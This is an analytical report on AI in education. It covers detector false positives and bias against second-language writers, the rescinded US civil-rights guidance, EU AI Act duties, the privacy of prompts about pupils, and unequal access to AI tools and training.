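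In the best-known test of this problem, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to about 12%.

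Later tests of detectors are more favourable. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues, also at the Educational Testing Service, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate admissions, and reported near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts such as news articles, reviews and extracts from novels. The best commercial product had a false-positive rate close to zero, while the open-source detector was far less accurate.

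So detectors need not have the very high error rate of 2023. But a school cannot learn much from either result about the product it uses, because the GRE detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of essay, and the Chicago comparison did not focus on pupils writing in a second language. A free online checker could still have a very high error rate.

### How many accused pupils are innocent

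A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest essays that it wrongly flags. A teacher who is about to accuse someone needs a different figure, the share of flagged essays that are honest. If h is the share of all essays that are honest, f the false-positive rate and d the share of AI-written essays that the detector catches, then:

share of accused pupils who are innocent = hf / (hf + (1 − h)d)

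Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, of which 900 are honest and 100 are written by AI. The detector wrongly flags 2% of the honest essays, which is 18, and catches 80% of the AI-written ones, which is 80. About 18% of the 98 accused pupils are therefore innocent. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed rates, with the detector still catching 80% of AI-written essays.

| False-positive rate | 70% of essays honest | 90% honest | 99% honest |
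|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% of the accused are innocent | 10% | 55% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 71% |
| 10% | 23% | 53% | 93% |

A detector's accusations are least reliable where cheating is rarest. If almost every student in a class is honest, even a 1% error rate makes most accusations false.

An average can also hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 essays come from second-language writers, and 90% of essays in each group are honest. If the false-positive rate is 1% for native speakers and 10% for second-language writers, the detector will wrongly flag about eight native speakers and nine second-language writers. The supplier can truthfully advertise an overall false-positive rate of 1.9%, even though second-language writers make up a tenth of the pupils and receive more than half of the false accusations.

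The risk also grows over a school career. If each result were independent, a pupil who handed in 20 honest essays would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag at a false-flag rate of 1%, and an 88% chance at 10%. In practice, the flags will probably cluster on the same pupils, because a person's style doesn't change much from one essay to the next.

Running a second detector helps less than one might expect, for much the same reason. If the seven detectors in the Stanford study had made independent mistakes, all seven would have flagged about 3% of the 91 honest essays. Instead, all seven flagged 18 of them, or about 20%.

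### The American guidance and its withdrawal

In November 2024, the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces anti-discrimination law in schools and universities, published its first document on AI, K-12 Dive reported. The document, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes 21 hypothetical cases that could lead the office to open an investigation. It states that it creates no new legal standards and that opening an investigation is not a finding of discrimination.

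In one case, a teacher runs book reports through a free AI detector that makes few mistakes with native English speakers but many with other pupils. It flags the only two English learners in the class, who wrote their reports themselves. The teacher fails them both, and when one pupil's parent appeals, the principal accepts the detector's result.

Another example concerns Section 504 plans, which set out the support a school must give a pupil with a disability. A school uses a generative AI tool to write the plans for all its pupils with diabetes, and nobody reviews them. The plans are almost identical, and some do not fit the child. This is nearly the reverse of what Common Sense Media found, since here the tool does not account for differences between pupils that ought to matter.

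The document also covers predictive software. A school uses a program to estimate each pupil's risk of serious misconduct from old discipline records, and it tends to give Black pupils high scores. The principal defends the program because it never receives anyone's race, but the records themselves can be biased. Suppose 20 of 100 Black pupils and 20 of 100 white pupils break the same rule, but staff record 16 of the Black pupils and 8 of the white ones. A program trained on these records will learn that Black pupils are twice as great a risk. It can learn this without a field for race if other details, such as earlier suspensions, carry the same information.

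In *Need Guidance on How to Avoid AI Pitfalls?*, Prothero (2024) quoted TeachAI leader Pat Yongpradit, who called the examples "quite real". Yongpradit recommended that schools discuss them in staff meetings and warned against concluding that AI is simply bad.

The Trump administration then withdrew much of the surrounding policy. Chalkbeat's *Trump administration rolls back pivotal guidance about educational rights of English learners* (2025) reported that the administration had rescinded a 2015 letter on English learners' rights without a public explanation. On 23 July 2026, the Education Department removed "disparate impact" provisions from its rules on race and national origin. Under those provisions, a policy that disproportionately harmed one group could count as discrimination even if the harm was unintended. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported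 that the change took effect immediately, without public comment. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reported that by early November the two departments had withdrawn seven more civil rights documents, some of them on English learners.

On 3 December 2026 the department announced that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents. Klein (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* that the AI document was among them. The department called the documents "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary" (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*). Education Secretary Linda McMahon argued that the backlog burdened the public and used up the department's resources, and that decisions should return to state and local leaders. A presidential order of January 2025 also requires agencies to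 scrap ten existing rules or guidance documents for each new one.

Parts of the AI document were out of date. A court had struck down one set of the sex discrimination rules it discusses, as its January 2025 revision notes, and the document also referred readers to guidance on English learners. The detector and diabetes cases were not out of date. The argument for local control also assumes that states will fill the gap. Nearly all the documents Memon and colleagues examined mention algorithmic bias, but only half mention English learners.

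*Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) quotes an expert who expected the withdrawal to confuse schools. Civil rights groups had already objected more strongly to the July rule change. Sixty organisations wrote that it had "no basis in law or morality". Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said districts would be more likely to keep a harmful policy if they knew the department would not investigate it.

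The department replies that the old standard was itself discriminatory. In *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026), a spokesperson says that earlier administrations had pushed schools to discipline pupils differently by race to equalise the results. This is a serious objection to quotas in discipline, but a much weaker objection to checking whether a detector makes more mistakes with some pupils, because a more accurate detector would not require the school to treat anyone differently.

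### What federal law still requires

Rescinding guidance does not change federal anti-discrimination laws, none of which exempts decisions made by software. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, and Title IX bans sex discrimination in education. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act requires public schools to meet the individual needs of pupils with disabilities, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local bodies whether or not they receive federal funds.

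The case about diabetes plans is therefore almost as strong as it was in 2024, since it depends on whether each plan fits the child and does not require a comparison between races. The detector case is less certain, because a higher error rate alone is now unlikely to persuade the department to act. However, Title VI still protects English learners, and the 2024 document based that case on their right to take part equally in lessons.

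The misconduct score is even harder to challenge. For a claim of different treatment, the Office for Civil Rights usually asked whether a school treated similar pupils differently by race, whether it had a legitimate reason, and whether that reason was a pretext. A principal who sincerely trusts a race-blind program can argue that the reason was not a pretext. The disparate impact rule suited such a program better because it did not depend on what the principal believed.

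Families can't easily take over this enforcement. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI (Education Week, 2026). Enforcing that standard was then mainly up to the department, which has now stopped doing so. Families may still sue over intentional discrimination, but a parent will rarely be able to show intent when the decision came from a supplier's model.

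The department justified leaving mandatory bias testing out of its April 2026 grant priority partly by pointing to existing law. Three months later, it removed the part of its own rules that applied most directly to unintentional bias in software, which weakens that justification.

### The European Union's high-risk category

American discrimination law mostly applies to schools, and usually after a pupil has been harmed, whereas the EU's AI Act places many duties on suppliers before a product goes on sale. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect prohibited behaviour during tests. Suppliers of such systems must examine their data for bias, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated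 Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) treats these requirements as a reason to keep records of how AI wrote each test question and who reviewed it.

Of the three school tasks, only grading essays with software sold for that purpose clearly belongs on the list. A detector that a teacher runs on homework is doubtful, because the item on prohibited behaviour refers to tests. A behaviour plan may fall outside the list unless it helps decide where or at what level a pupil is taught. Classification under the Act also depends on a system's intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk merely because it could grade essays. But a school that adopts one for official grading may take on some of the supplier's duties, which few schools are equipped to carry out.

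These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A pupil who started a two-year course in September 2025 could finish it before the protections begin.

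### Whether the usual remedies work

Suppliers are in the best position to test for bias, because they can run thousands of prompts that differ only in a name. The results are useful to a school only if the supplier reports each group separately, because an average, such as the 1.9% figure, can mask differences between groups. The samples also need to be large. If a detector wrongly flags none of 91 honest essays, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a supplier would need about 300 honest essays from each group with no false flags. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

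Human oversight can fail, even though teachers' knowledge of their pupils makes it seem a stronger safeguard. In many of the Office for Civil Rights' cases, a person with authority hears the complaint and sides with the software. In one, a special education teacher warns that a program is drafting unsuitable plans for Black pupils, and the principal replies that the school lacks the resources to review them all. This problem is realistic, since reviewing 400 plans for 20 minutes each would take 133 hours.

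Human oversight works best when the reviewer has evidence that the software lacked. A teacher can look at a pupil's earlier drafts or ask her to explain her argument, and a nurse can see that a diabetes plan doesn't fit the child. Reviewers are poor at spotting differences that show only across many pupils, because each case looks reasonable by itself. A pupil's name can influence teachers too, so a biased teacher's review may leave the bias in place or make it worse.

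Teachers who audit AI tools can catch errors that a supplier would not think to look for. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. They cite a ChatGPT answer that described a tragic end to Captain Cook's visit but omitted the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. The educators wanted tools that would trace where an answer came from, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. The workshops produced designs rather than a tested tool, so they do not show how many errors teachers would catch in practice.

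Zhao and colleagues also point out that teachers often lack the time, tools or training to check AI output, and recommend that communities audit it together instead of leaving it to individuals. The required sample size supports this recommendation. An auditor would need about 290 plans per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30% in the earlier example. No single teacher will collect that many, but a ministry could generate all 580 in an afternoon.

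## Privacy of what students and teachers type

A teacher who wants a useful support plan from a chatbot has to describe a real pupil. Suppose a teacher at an English secondary school pastes in notes on a Year 8 girl with epilepsy. The notes include her name, her medication, an account of a seizure during a maths lesson and a remark that her parents have just separated. The company that runs the chatbot now has a copy of the notes, and what it may do with them depends largely on which account the teacher used.

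### The path of the notes

The account links the notes to the teacher's name and email address, and a school email address also identifies the school. Using a tool without logging in helps only a little. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* warns that some tools also record a school's location, IP address (the number that identifies its internet connection), system and browser, and that third parties may be able to view or buy this information.

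The provider stores the prompt and the answer in its logs so that the teacher can return to the conversation and the company can investigate faults and abuse. Deleting a chat does not clear it from the logs immediately. OpenAI, for example, normally takes up to 30 days to erase it.

Employees or contractors may read some of the logs. Automated filters flag conversations that seem to involve violence, abuse or self-harm, and notes on a vulnerable child can easily contain words that trigger these filters. Google has warned users of the consumer version of its Gemini chatbot not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

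The provider may also train future models on the notes. Models can reproduce personal details from their training text even though they do not store it as a file, according to research cited in *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025). In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. The risk to any one pupil is probably small, because the researchers had to generate hundreds of thousands of samples to find these passages. But once a company has trained a model on a document, it has no reliable way to remove that document's influence.

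If the teacher used an education product, more than one company probably handled the notes, and each may keep its own logs. Many of these products send each prompt to a model run by a firm such as OpenAI or Google, and their suppliers often rent storage from another firm.

Courts can also order AI companies to keep or hand over chat logs. In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones until September, but not ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions. In January 2026 another judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the lawsuit.

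Finally, a hacker can steal the notes, or the teacher can publish them by accident. A teacher who sends a colleague a link to the conversation instead of the finished plan also shares the notes. In 2025 some ChatGPT users ticked a box that let search engines list their shared chats, apparently without understanding what it did. Reporters found about 4,500 of these chats through Google, and OpenAI then removed the option.

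### Why removing the name may not be enough

The Department for Education gives schools an example of safer use. A school administrator types notes about a child's behaviour into a free AI tool, leaving out personal data, and asks it to draft an email to the parent. The administrator adds the pupil's name and class afterwards. This works well if the notes describe something common, such as late homework.

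It works much less well for the girl with epilepsy. Suppose her school has 1,000 pupils, a tenth of them are girls in Year 8, and one pupil in 200 has epilepsy. If these characteristics are independent, the expected number of other matching pupils is 999 × 0.1 × 0.005, or about 0.5, and the chance that she is the only match is about 61%. If one pupil in ten has recently separated parents, that detail reduces the expected number to 0.05 and raises the chance to about 95%. A classmate's parent could identify her from the notes even without her name, and the provider may know which school she attends.

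People can be identified in much larger populations too. In 2019 Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic details would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A disclosure also doesn't have to be in writing. NYSED's *Determinations of the Chief Privacy Officer*, a list of rulings from New York State's education department, includes a parent's 2022 complaint that a school had implicitly disclosed information about a child by giving ice cream to pupils whose reading had improved, although nobody had read out any scores.

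Under European law, information is personal data if someone could reasonably link it to an individual, even without a name. American law applies a similar standard to school records, based on whether a reasonable person in the school community could identify the pupil. A teacher who deletes only the name should therefore assume that the law still protects the notes.

Chalkbeat's *9 tips on how to protect student privacy when using AI tools* (2024) suggests asking a chatbot for a blank support plan template, which the teacher can then fill in without AI. It also warns that even having a chatbot alphabetize a list of students and their grades could violate their privacy. A blank template is safe because it contains nothing about the student, but for the same reason the chatbot can't adapt it to her, so the teacher still has to do that harder part of the work.

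### Personal accounts and school contracts

Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025) reports that products for education, such as ChatGPT Edu, do not train on student data, but some consumer versions of ChatGPT and other chatbots have different policies. Teachers can often turn off training in a personal account, but Chalkbeat notes that this does not necessarily make the tool comply with student privacy rules. Providers can also change their terms. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users opted out. For users who did not opt out, it would keep chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The terms for its education and business accounts did not change.

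The table compares typical arrangements, though individual products vary.

| | Personal account | School or university contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the terms | The teacher, with a click | The institution, which can sometimes negotiate |
| Training on prompts | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Usually ruled out |
| How long the provider keeps prompts | The provider decides | The contract can set a limit |
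| Subcontractors | The provider chooses them | The contract can require the institution's approval |
| After a breach | The provider deals with the teacher, if anyone | The provider must usually tell the institution |

Chalkbeat's *AI tools and student data* (2024) describes how Khanmigo, a tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, and MagicSchool, a set of tools for teachers, repeatedly warn teachers not to disclose pupils' personal data and try to detect and delete any they enter. Such software can find a name or a phone number fairly easily, but it will have more trouble recognising that a mention of a seizure in a particular maths lesson identifies someone.

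A contract can also give the institution more information about its users. A Duke University student, writing about the arrival of ChatGPT Edu there, wondered whether signing up meant agreeing to be monitored by the university. According to the University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu*, the university cannot see individual conversations but does collect data about each user's activity, linked to a name, email address and role. English schools may see much more, because the Department for Education's product standards call for logs of what pupils type and reports on how long each pupil uses the tool. Such logs could save a life, but they also record a pupil's most private conversations, which the school and the supplier must then protect.

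### Four incidents

The closest documented parallel to the teacher's prompt comes from child protection in the Australian state of Victoria. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes how a worker used ChatGPT to draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The department reported the incident in December 2023. OVIC found that the worker had typed in names and risk assessments. The resulting report contained errors that played down the risks to the child, though according to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* it did not change the outcome of the case.

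Nearly 900 of the department's staff, about 13%, visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and several similar tools for two years, as HCAMag's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH* reported.

The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. By June its developer, AllHere, had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff. A former senior engineer alleged that the company had unnecessarily shared prompts containing pupils' personal information with other firms and processed them on servers abroad. The district switched the chatbot off, and prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. The allegation was of careless handling rather than a known leak,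 so there is no count of pupils harmed. Ng and colleagues cite the collapse because it left unclear what would happen to the data AllHere had collected.

The largest incident, a breach of the school records software company PowerSchool in December 2024, did not involve generative AI. A hacker used a stolen password to enter the company's support portal and copied data on more than 60 million pupils and about 10 million teachers, according to American prosecutors. For some pupils, this included medical information. PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted, but months later someone used it to try to extort money from individual school districts. A judge sentenced the hacker, a college student, to four years in prison. The schools had contracts with PowerSchool, but Alberta OIPC's *Investigation Report Regarding PowerSchool Breach* (2025), from the Canadian province's privacy regulator,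 discusses some that did not mention Alberta's privacy law.

Institutional chatbot accounts have had smaller privacy failures. In March 2026 Fast Company reported that Luc Rocher, by then an associate professor at Oxford, could see which projects many colleagues had worked on with ChatGPT Edu and how often they had used it for each. He could not see anyone's private code. Rocher told the university and OpenAI, and went to the press after a response he considered inadequate.

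### What the law requires and who can consent

American law covers school records and children's online data separately. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) bars schools that receive federal education money from disclosing a pupil's records without consent. It makes an exception for a supplier that does work the school's own staff would otherwise do, if the school directly controls how the supplier uses the records. A school can get this control through a good contract, but almost certainly not through a teacher's free account. Enforcement is weak because the federal government's main penalty is to withdraw funding, which it has never done under this law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under it.

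The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It covers what the child types, so it would not apply to the notes an adult entered about the girl, even if she were 12. Updated rules, which companies had to follow from April 2026, require separate parental consent before a service passes a child's data to another company to train AI.

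The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the very similar British law cover both cases. The school is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is its "processor", which may use the data only on the school's instructions. Both laws give health data extra protection and require an impact assessment for high-risk uses. A supplier that trains its own model on the notes is going beyond the school's instructions, so it needs its own legal basis. The Department for Education warns schools that such training could be a data breach.

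| Rule | Who gives permission | Age at which this changes |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA, for data that a service collects from a child | Parent | 13 |
| FERPA, for disclosing school records | Parent, then the student | 18, or on entering college |
| GDPR, where an online service relies on consent | Parent, then the child | 16, or as low as 13 if the country chooses |
| English product standards, for commercial use of a pupil's work | Parent or guardian, then the pupil | 18 |

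Schools don't always need this permission. American regulators have long let a school consent on a parent's behalf under COPPA if the service uses the data only for education. European schools mostly rely on their public duty to teach rather than on consent, because a pupil who would miss a lesson by refusing isn't free to refuse.

Under the English standards, a supplier that wants to train a model on a fifteen-year-old's essay needs a parent's permission, because the pupil owns the copyright. For the personal data in the essay, however, the Department for Education asks only for an "appropriate lawful basis". The department says that for AI products used by children, the British regulator currently expects this basis to be the company's legitimate interest, which does not require consent. Parents have even less say over the teacher's notes, because the school probably owns the copyright.

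### What ministries ask of educators and students

In its guide, the Chinese Ministry of Education forbids teachers to enter personal information or exam questions into AI tools, but only tells pupils and parents to avoid entering personal information. The stricter rule for teachers is reasonable, because they handle other people's confidential information, while a child who types her own name mostly risks her own privacy. But the ministry also suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant when they feel anxious about their studies, and that schools use AI to analyse pupils' behaviour and warn of psychological crises. It is hard to see how pupils or schools could do this without entering personal information. The ministry may expect schools to use only whitelisted tools for these purposes, but its ban on teachers entering personal information makes no exception for such tools.

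The UAE's classroom manual bans entering any personal data about pupils, teachers or parents into AI systems, including names, photographs, recordings and contact details. Gulf News also reported that AI may not record or transcribe a lesson without explicit consent from everyone involved. Taken literally, the manual forbids teachers from including personal data in a prompt even when the tool's contract has strong privacy terms.

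In November 2026 the ministry gave UAE families a similar list. *Does your child use AI?* (Ata, 2026) reports seven things that pupils and parents should not share: personal information, school login details, identity card numbers, photographs, locations, private family information and sensitive school data. The same guide suggests 12 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Families may well open personal accounts for these, which usually requires at least an email address. The reported advice does not include checking whether the company trains on what a child types.

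DepEd Imus City's *Foundational Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Basic Education* (2026) passes the Philippines' national order on to local schools. It requires a privacy impact assessment before a school deploys any AI system, and an entry in a national registry. The order's assessment guide includes questions about whether the information is sensitive, such as health records, and whether it will go to organisations that did not routinely have it before. The answer to both would be yes for the notes on the girl.

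Philippine teachers and learners must also declare their use of AI. The sample form for teachers includes a statement that they shared no confidential learner information with the tool, while the form for learners does not. Both forms include a request for the prompts. A teacher who had pasted a learner's medical notes into a prompt would have to copy them onto the form or leave them out, and could not honestly sign it either way. For children from kindergarten to Grade 3, schools must supervise AI use and notify parents, according to GMA News' *DepEd issues AI guidelines for basic education, bans facial recognition tools*. Notifying parents does not give them the right to refuse.

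*Are our schools ready for AI?* (Huesca, 2026) points out that the registry can only list software that schools officially deploy, so it leaves out chatbots on pupils' own phones. The assessments have the same gap.

Australia's framework covers pupils and staff together. Under clause 6.3, everyone should take "appropriate care" when entering information that could compromise someone's privacy. Under clause 6.2, schools should tell their communities what data a tool collects, uses and shares, and seek consent "where needed", but the clause does not specify when that is. In clause 6.1, the strongest of the three, the National AI in Schools Taskforce wants schools to use AI in ways that avoid unnecessary data collection, limit retention and "prohibit the sale of student data". The Australian Department of Education's *AI framework for schools released* quoted this clause when the minister announced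 the framework. The clause does not mention training, though, and a company could train its own model on pupils' essays without selling them.

The framework also has little direct control over suppliers. *Schools told not to use AI tools that sell students' data* (How, 2023) reported that the final version softened a principle aimed at vendors. By 2025, the National AI in Schools Taskforce had started work on national expectations for companies that develop AI for schools.

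England's product standards already ask suppliers to assess privacy risks throughout a product's life and to explain regularly, in language children can understand, what data they collect and where it goes. Suppliers should not use personal data for commercial purposes, including model training, without confirming that they have a lawful basis. These are the most useful privacy clauses in any of the directives because they are addressed to the companies that hold the data.

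### University guidelines

Universities mostly write their own rules. Ng and colleagues analysed AI guidelines collected between June and December 2024 from 43 universities in 12 countries, along with guidance from 19 of the universities' IT departments. Thirty of the 43 discuss personal or sensitive information. Only eight mention malicious use, and four mention technical weaknesses in the tools, including "jailbreaking" (getting around a chatbot's restrictions).

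The researchers object mainly that the guidelines shift responsibility to individual students and staff. The University of California, Los Angeles, makes users responsible for learning the tools' limits and risks. Berkeley warns that people who click to accept a company's terms without authority to sign for the university "may face personal consequences". Yet few of the guidelines include a detailed evaluation of particular products' privacy, so students have to choose among dozens of tools with little help. Of the 19 IT departments, 16 just refer people to existing data protection policies.

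Some universities do more. Berkeley sorts its data into protection levels and lists which tools may receive each level. Several universities in North America, Britain and Australia carry out privacy impact assessments, while Asian universities' published guidelines do not mention them. A few of the richer universities licensed a chatbot for everyone. Ng and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on individuals, but see a risk that universities will leave privacy protection to the vendor and accept its standard terms.

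The sample consists mainly of highly ranked universities with guidelines in English, so practice elsewhere is probably weaker. It is also two years old, and licences have spread since. Oxford's *Use Generative AI services safely* now tells staff and students to use the university's licensed versions of ChatGPT and Copilot wherever possible. According to Wharton's *OpenAI*, the business school offers both ChatGPT Edu and a Claude workspace, and OpenAI does not train on what people enter in ChatGPT Edu. Not every institution can afford such accounts.

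### The American dispute over consent and disclosure

When the US Department of Education drafted its grant priority on AI in 2025, many commenters asked for privacy conditions. Many wanted schools to get parents' consent before using AI tools, and some asked for mandatory notices and a right to opt out. Others wanted vendors to disclose how they collect, use, protect and destroy student data, and whether they train models on it. Another suggestion was to make districts vet vendors' privacy policies and publish their findings.

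EdTrust's *Joint Comment on the Secretary's Supplemental Priority on Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), which seven advocacy groups signed, objected that meaningful discussion of privacy was "notably absent" from the draft priority. The groups argued that teachers and school leaders may not know how generative AI stores data and could unknowingly break the law.

The U.S. Department of Education made no changes in response to these requests. It replied in April 2026 that it was committed to upholding privacy law and the central role of families, but that safety and communication about technology were best decided at the state and local level.

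There is a reasonable case for this, since districts choose the tools and sign the contracts, and some states have stronger student privacy laws than the federal government. New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, covers suppliers as well as schools and requires the state to appoint a chief privacy officer for education. In 2023, a parent there could complain to that officer that a district's agreement with a software company broke the law. Mandatory consent can also make more work for teachers, who may have to plan two versions of a lesson if a few parents don't return the form.

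These arguments are much weaker against vendor disclosure. A parent can't judge a tool, and a small district can't compare two, without knowing what the vendor does with the data. The department was also setting conditions only for its own grants, so it could have asked applicants for this information without overriding any state.

### Whether telling users to be careful is enough

Most of the directives rely heavily on users being careful. Care prevents some harm, because nobody can steal, subpoena or train on information that a teacher never typed. But even very careful staff make mistakes. Suppose a school has 60 teachers who each send 10 prompts a week for 39 weeks, or 23,400 prompts a year in total. If only 0.5% of those contain personal data, that is still 117 prompts a year.

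The harm from these mistakes depends mostly on the terms of the account. If the provider deletes every prompt after 30 days, it will hold about 10 of the year's 117 at any one time. If it keeps them for five years, it will eventually hold about 585, even though the teachers are no less careful, and a hacker could take them all at once.

Users can't reduce that difference by typing more carefully, and most have no way to check it. A thirteen-year-old is unlikely to read a list of subcontractors, and teachers can't change what is on it. Institutions have more power, especially when they act together. In January 2024 Denmark's data protection authority told 53 municipalities that they had no legal basis for letting Google use data from pupils' school accounts to improve its own products. The municipalities then negotiated new terms that ended this use from August.

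## Unequal access to tools, languages and training

The Danish municipalities had some bargaining power over Google because there were 53 of them. A single poor school has much less, and if it can't pay for accounts with good terms, its pupils will use free chatbots or none. Besides an account, a pupil needs a device, an internet connection, a model good enough for the work, answers in a language she reads well and, if she has a disability, a tool she can operate. Her teacher has to know when the tool helps, and someone at home may have to supervise the homework.

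Unequal access to AI tools, language support and teacher training can lead to unequal learning. A pupil who shares one phone with two brothers gets less practice. One who runs out of free messages halfway through a problem may have to finish it with a weaker model, and one whose teacher has had no training may just copy the AI's answers.

If 80% of pupils had each of the six things, and having one were independent of having the others, about 26% would have all six. In practice the shortages overlap, because a family without a laptop is also less likely to pay for a subscription. More than 26% would therefore have all six, but pupils who lack one would often lack several, so a ministry that supplies only one may not help them much.

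### Devices and use

The widest gaps in equipment are between countries. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, also asks principals what their schools lack. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that in Zambia, Kenya, Cambodia, Colombia and Kyrgyzstan, over 64% of students attend schools whose principals say inadequate or poor-quality digital resources hinder teaching. In Singapore, Denmark and four other countries, the figure is 5% or less. A principal in Denmark may expect more than one in Kenya, so the real difference in equipment could be even larger.

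Within countries, public schools and schools with poorer pupils report more shortages of digital resources. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students in schools that lack these resources score 13 points lower in science on average, where 20 points is roughly a year of learning. The difference falls to 2 points after accounting for socio-economic background. Poor schools lack many other things too, so laptops alone would probably not close much of the gap.

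Only 14% of students in OECD countries never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, and these students tend to come from poorer families. The OECD suggests that a lack of devices, stable internet or paid tools may keep some of them from using it. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in a 2025 survey that 62% of teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, against 52% in households earning less. The gap is modest, probably because the basic version is free.

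AI use can also be high in poorer countries. CoinGeek, a technology news site, cites an ASEAN Foundation report that found 83% of Filipino students and 73% of educators used AI for education. The figures are surprisingly high for a country that is still building solar-powered schools for remote areas, and they may partly reflect who answered the survey.

### Languages

Models usually work best in languages with a lot of training text. In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a multiple-choice exam that people had translated into 14 languages. The model answered about 91% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria. A pupil who asked these questions in Yoruba would get about twice as many wrong answers as one who asked in Spanish.

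The gap was wider in 2023, when GPT-4 scored about 86% in English and 62% in Telugu, a major Indian language, on a similar exam. The two tests used different languages and translation methods, so comparing them doesn't give an exact rate of progress, and current models are probably better still. But a multiple-choice exam does not show whether a model can explain fractions to a ten-year-old in natural Yoruba, or whether it knows the Nigerian curriculum.

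Some languages are also more expensive to process. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A school that pays by the token would pay more for the same lesson in one of the more expensive languages, and a free user might reach the usage limit sooner. Newer models have reduced this difference but not eliminated it.

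If a generative AI tool gives worse answers in the local language, a school may use it in English instead. Pupils then get better answers, but those who already speak English at home benefit most.

### Disabled users

A chatbot can describe a picture to a blind pupil or turn speech into text for one who can't type. But a blind pupil who uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, may be unable to read an equation displayed as an image. Voice input can fail for someone with a speech impairment. If the class uses a chatbot for an assignment, a pupil who can't use it has to wait for help with work that classmates can start immediately.

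In its 2025 guidance on grants, the U.S. Department of Education recommended that AI tools be accessible to educators and family members with disabilities, as well as to children with disabilities. Few of the other directives recommend this for educators and family members.

### Teachers' training and schools' rules

Teachers' use of AI does not closely follow national wealth. According to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, about 75% of teachers in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used AI in 2024, but fewer than 20% did in France and Japan. In Chile, which is much poorer than France or Japan, the share was 55%. These figures come from TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers, which covers a broader range of AI than chatbots.

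Lack of training is a much more common obstacle than prohibition. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, reports that 75% of teachers who don't use AI say they lack the knowledge and skills, while only 12% say their school doesn't allow it. About 38% of teachers across the OECD report some training in AI.

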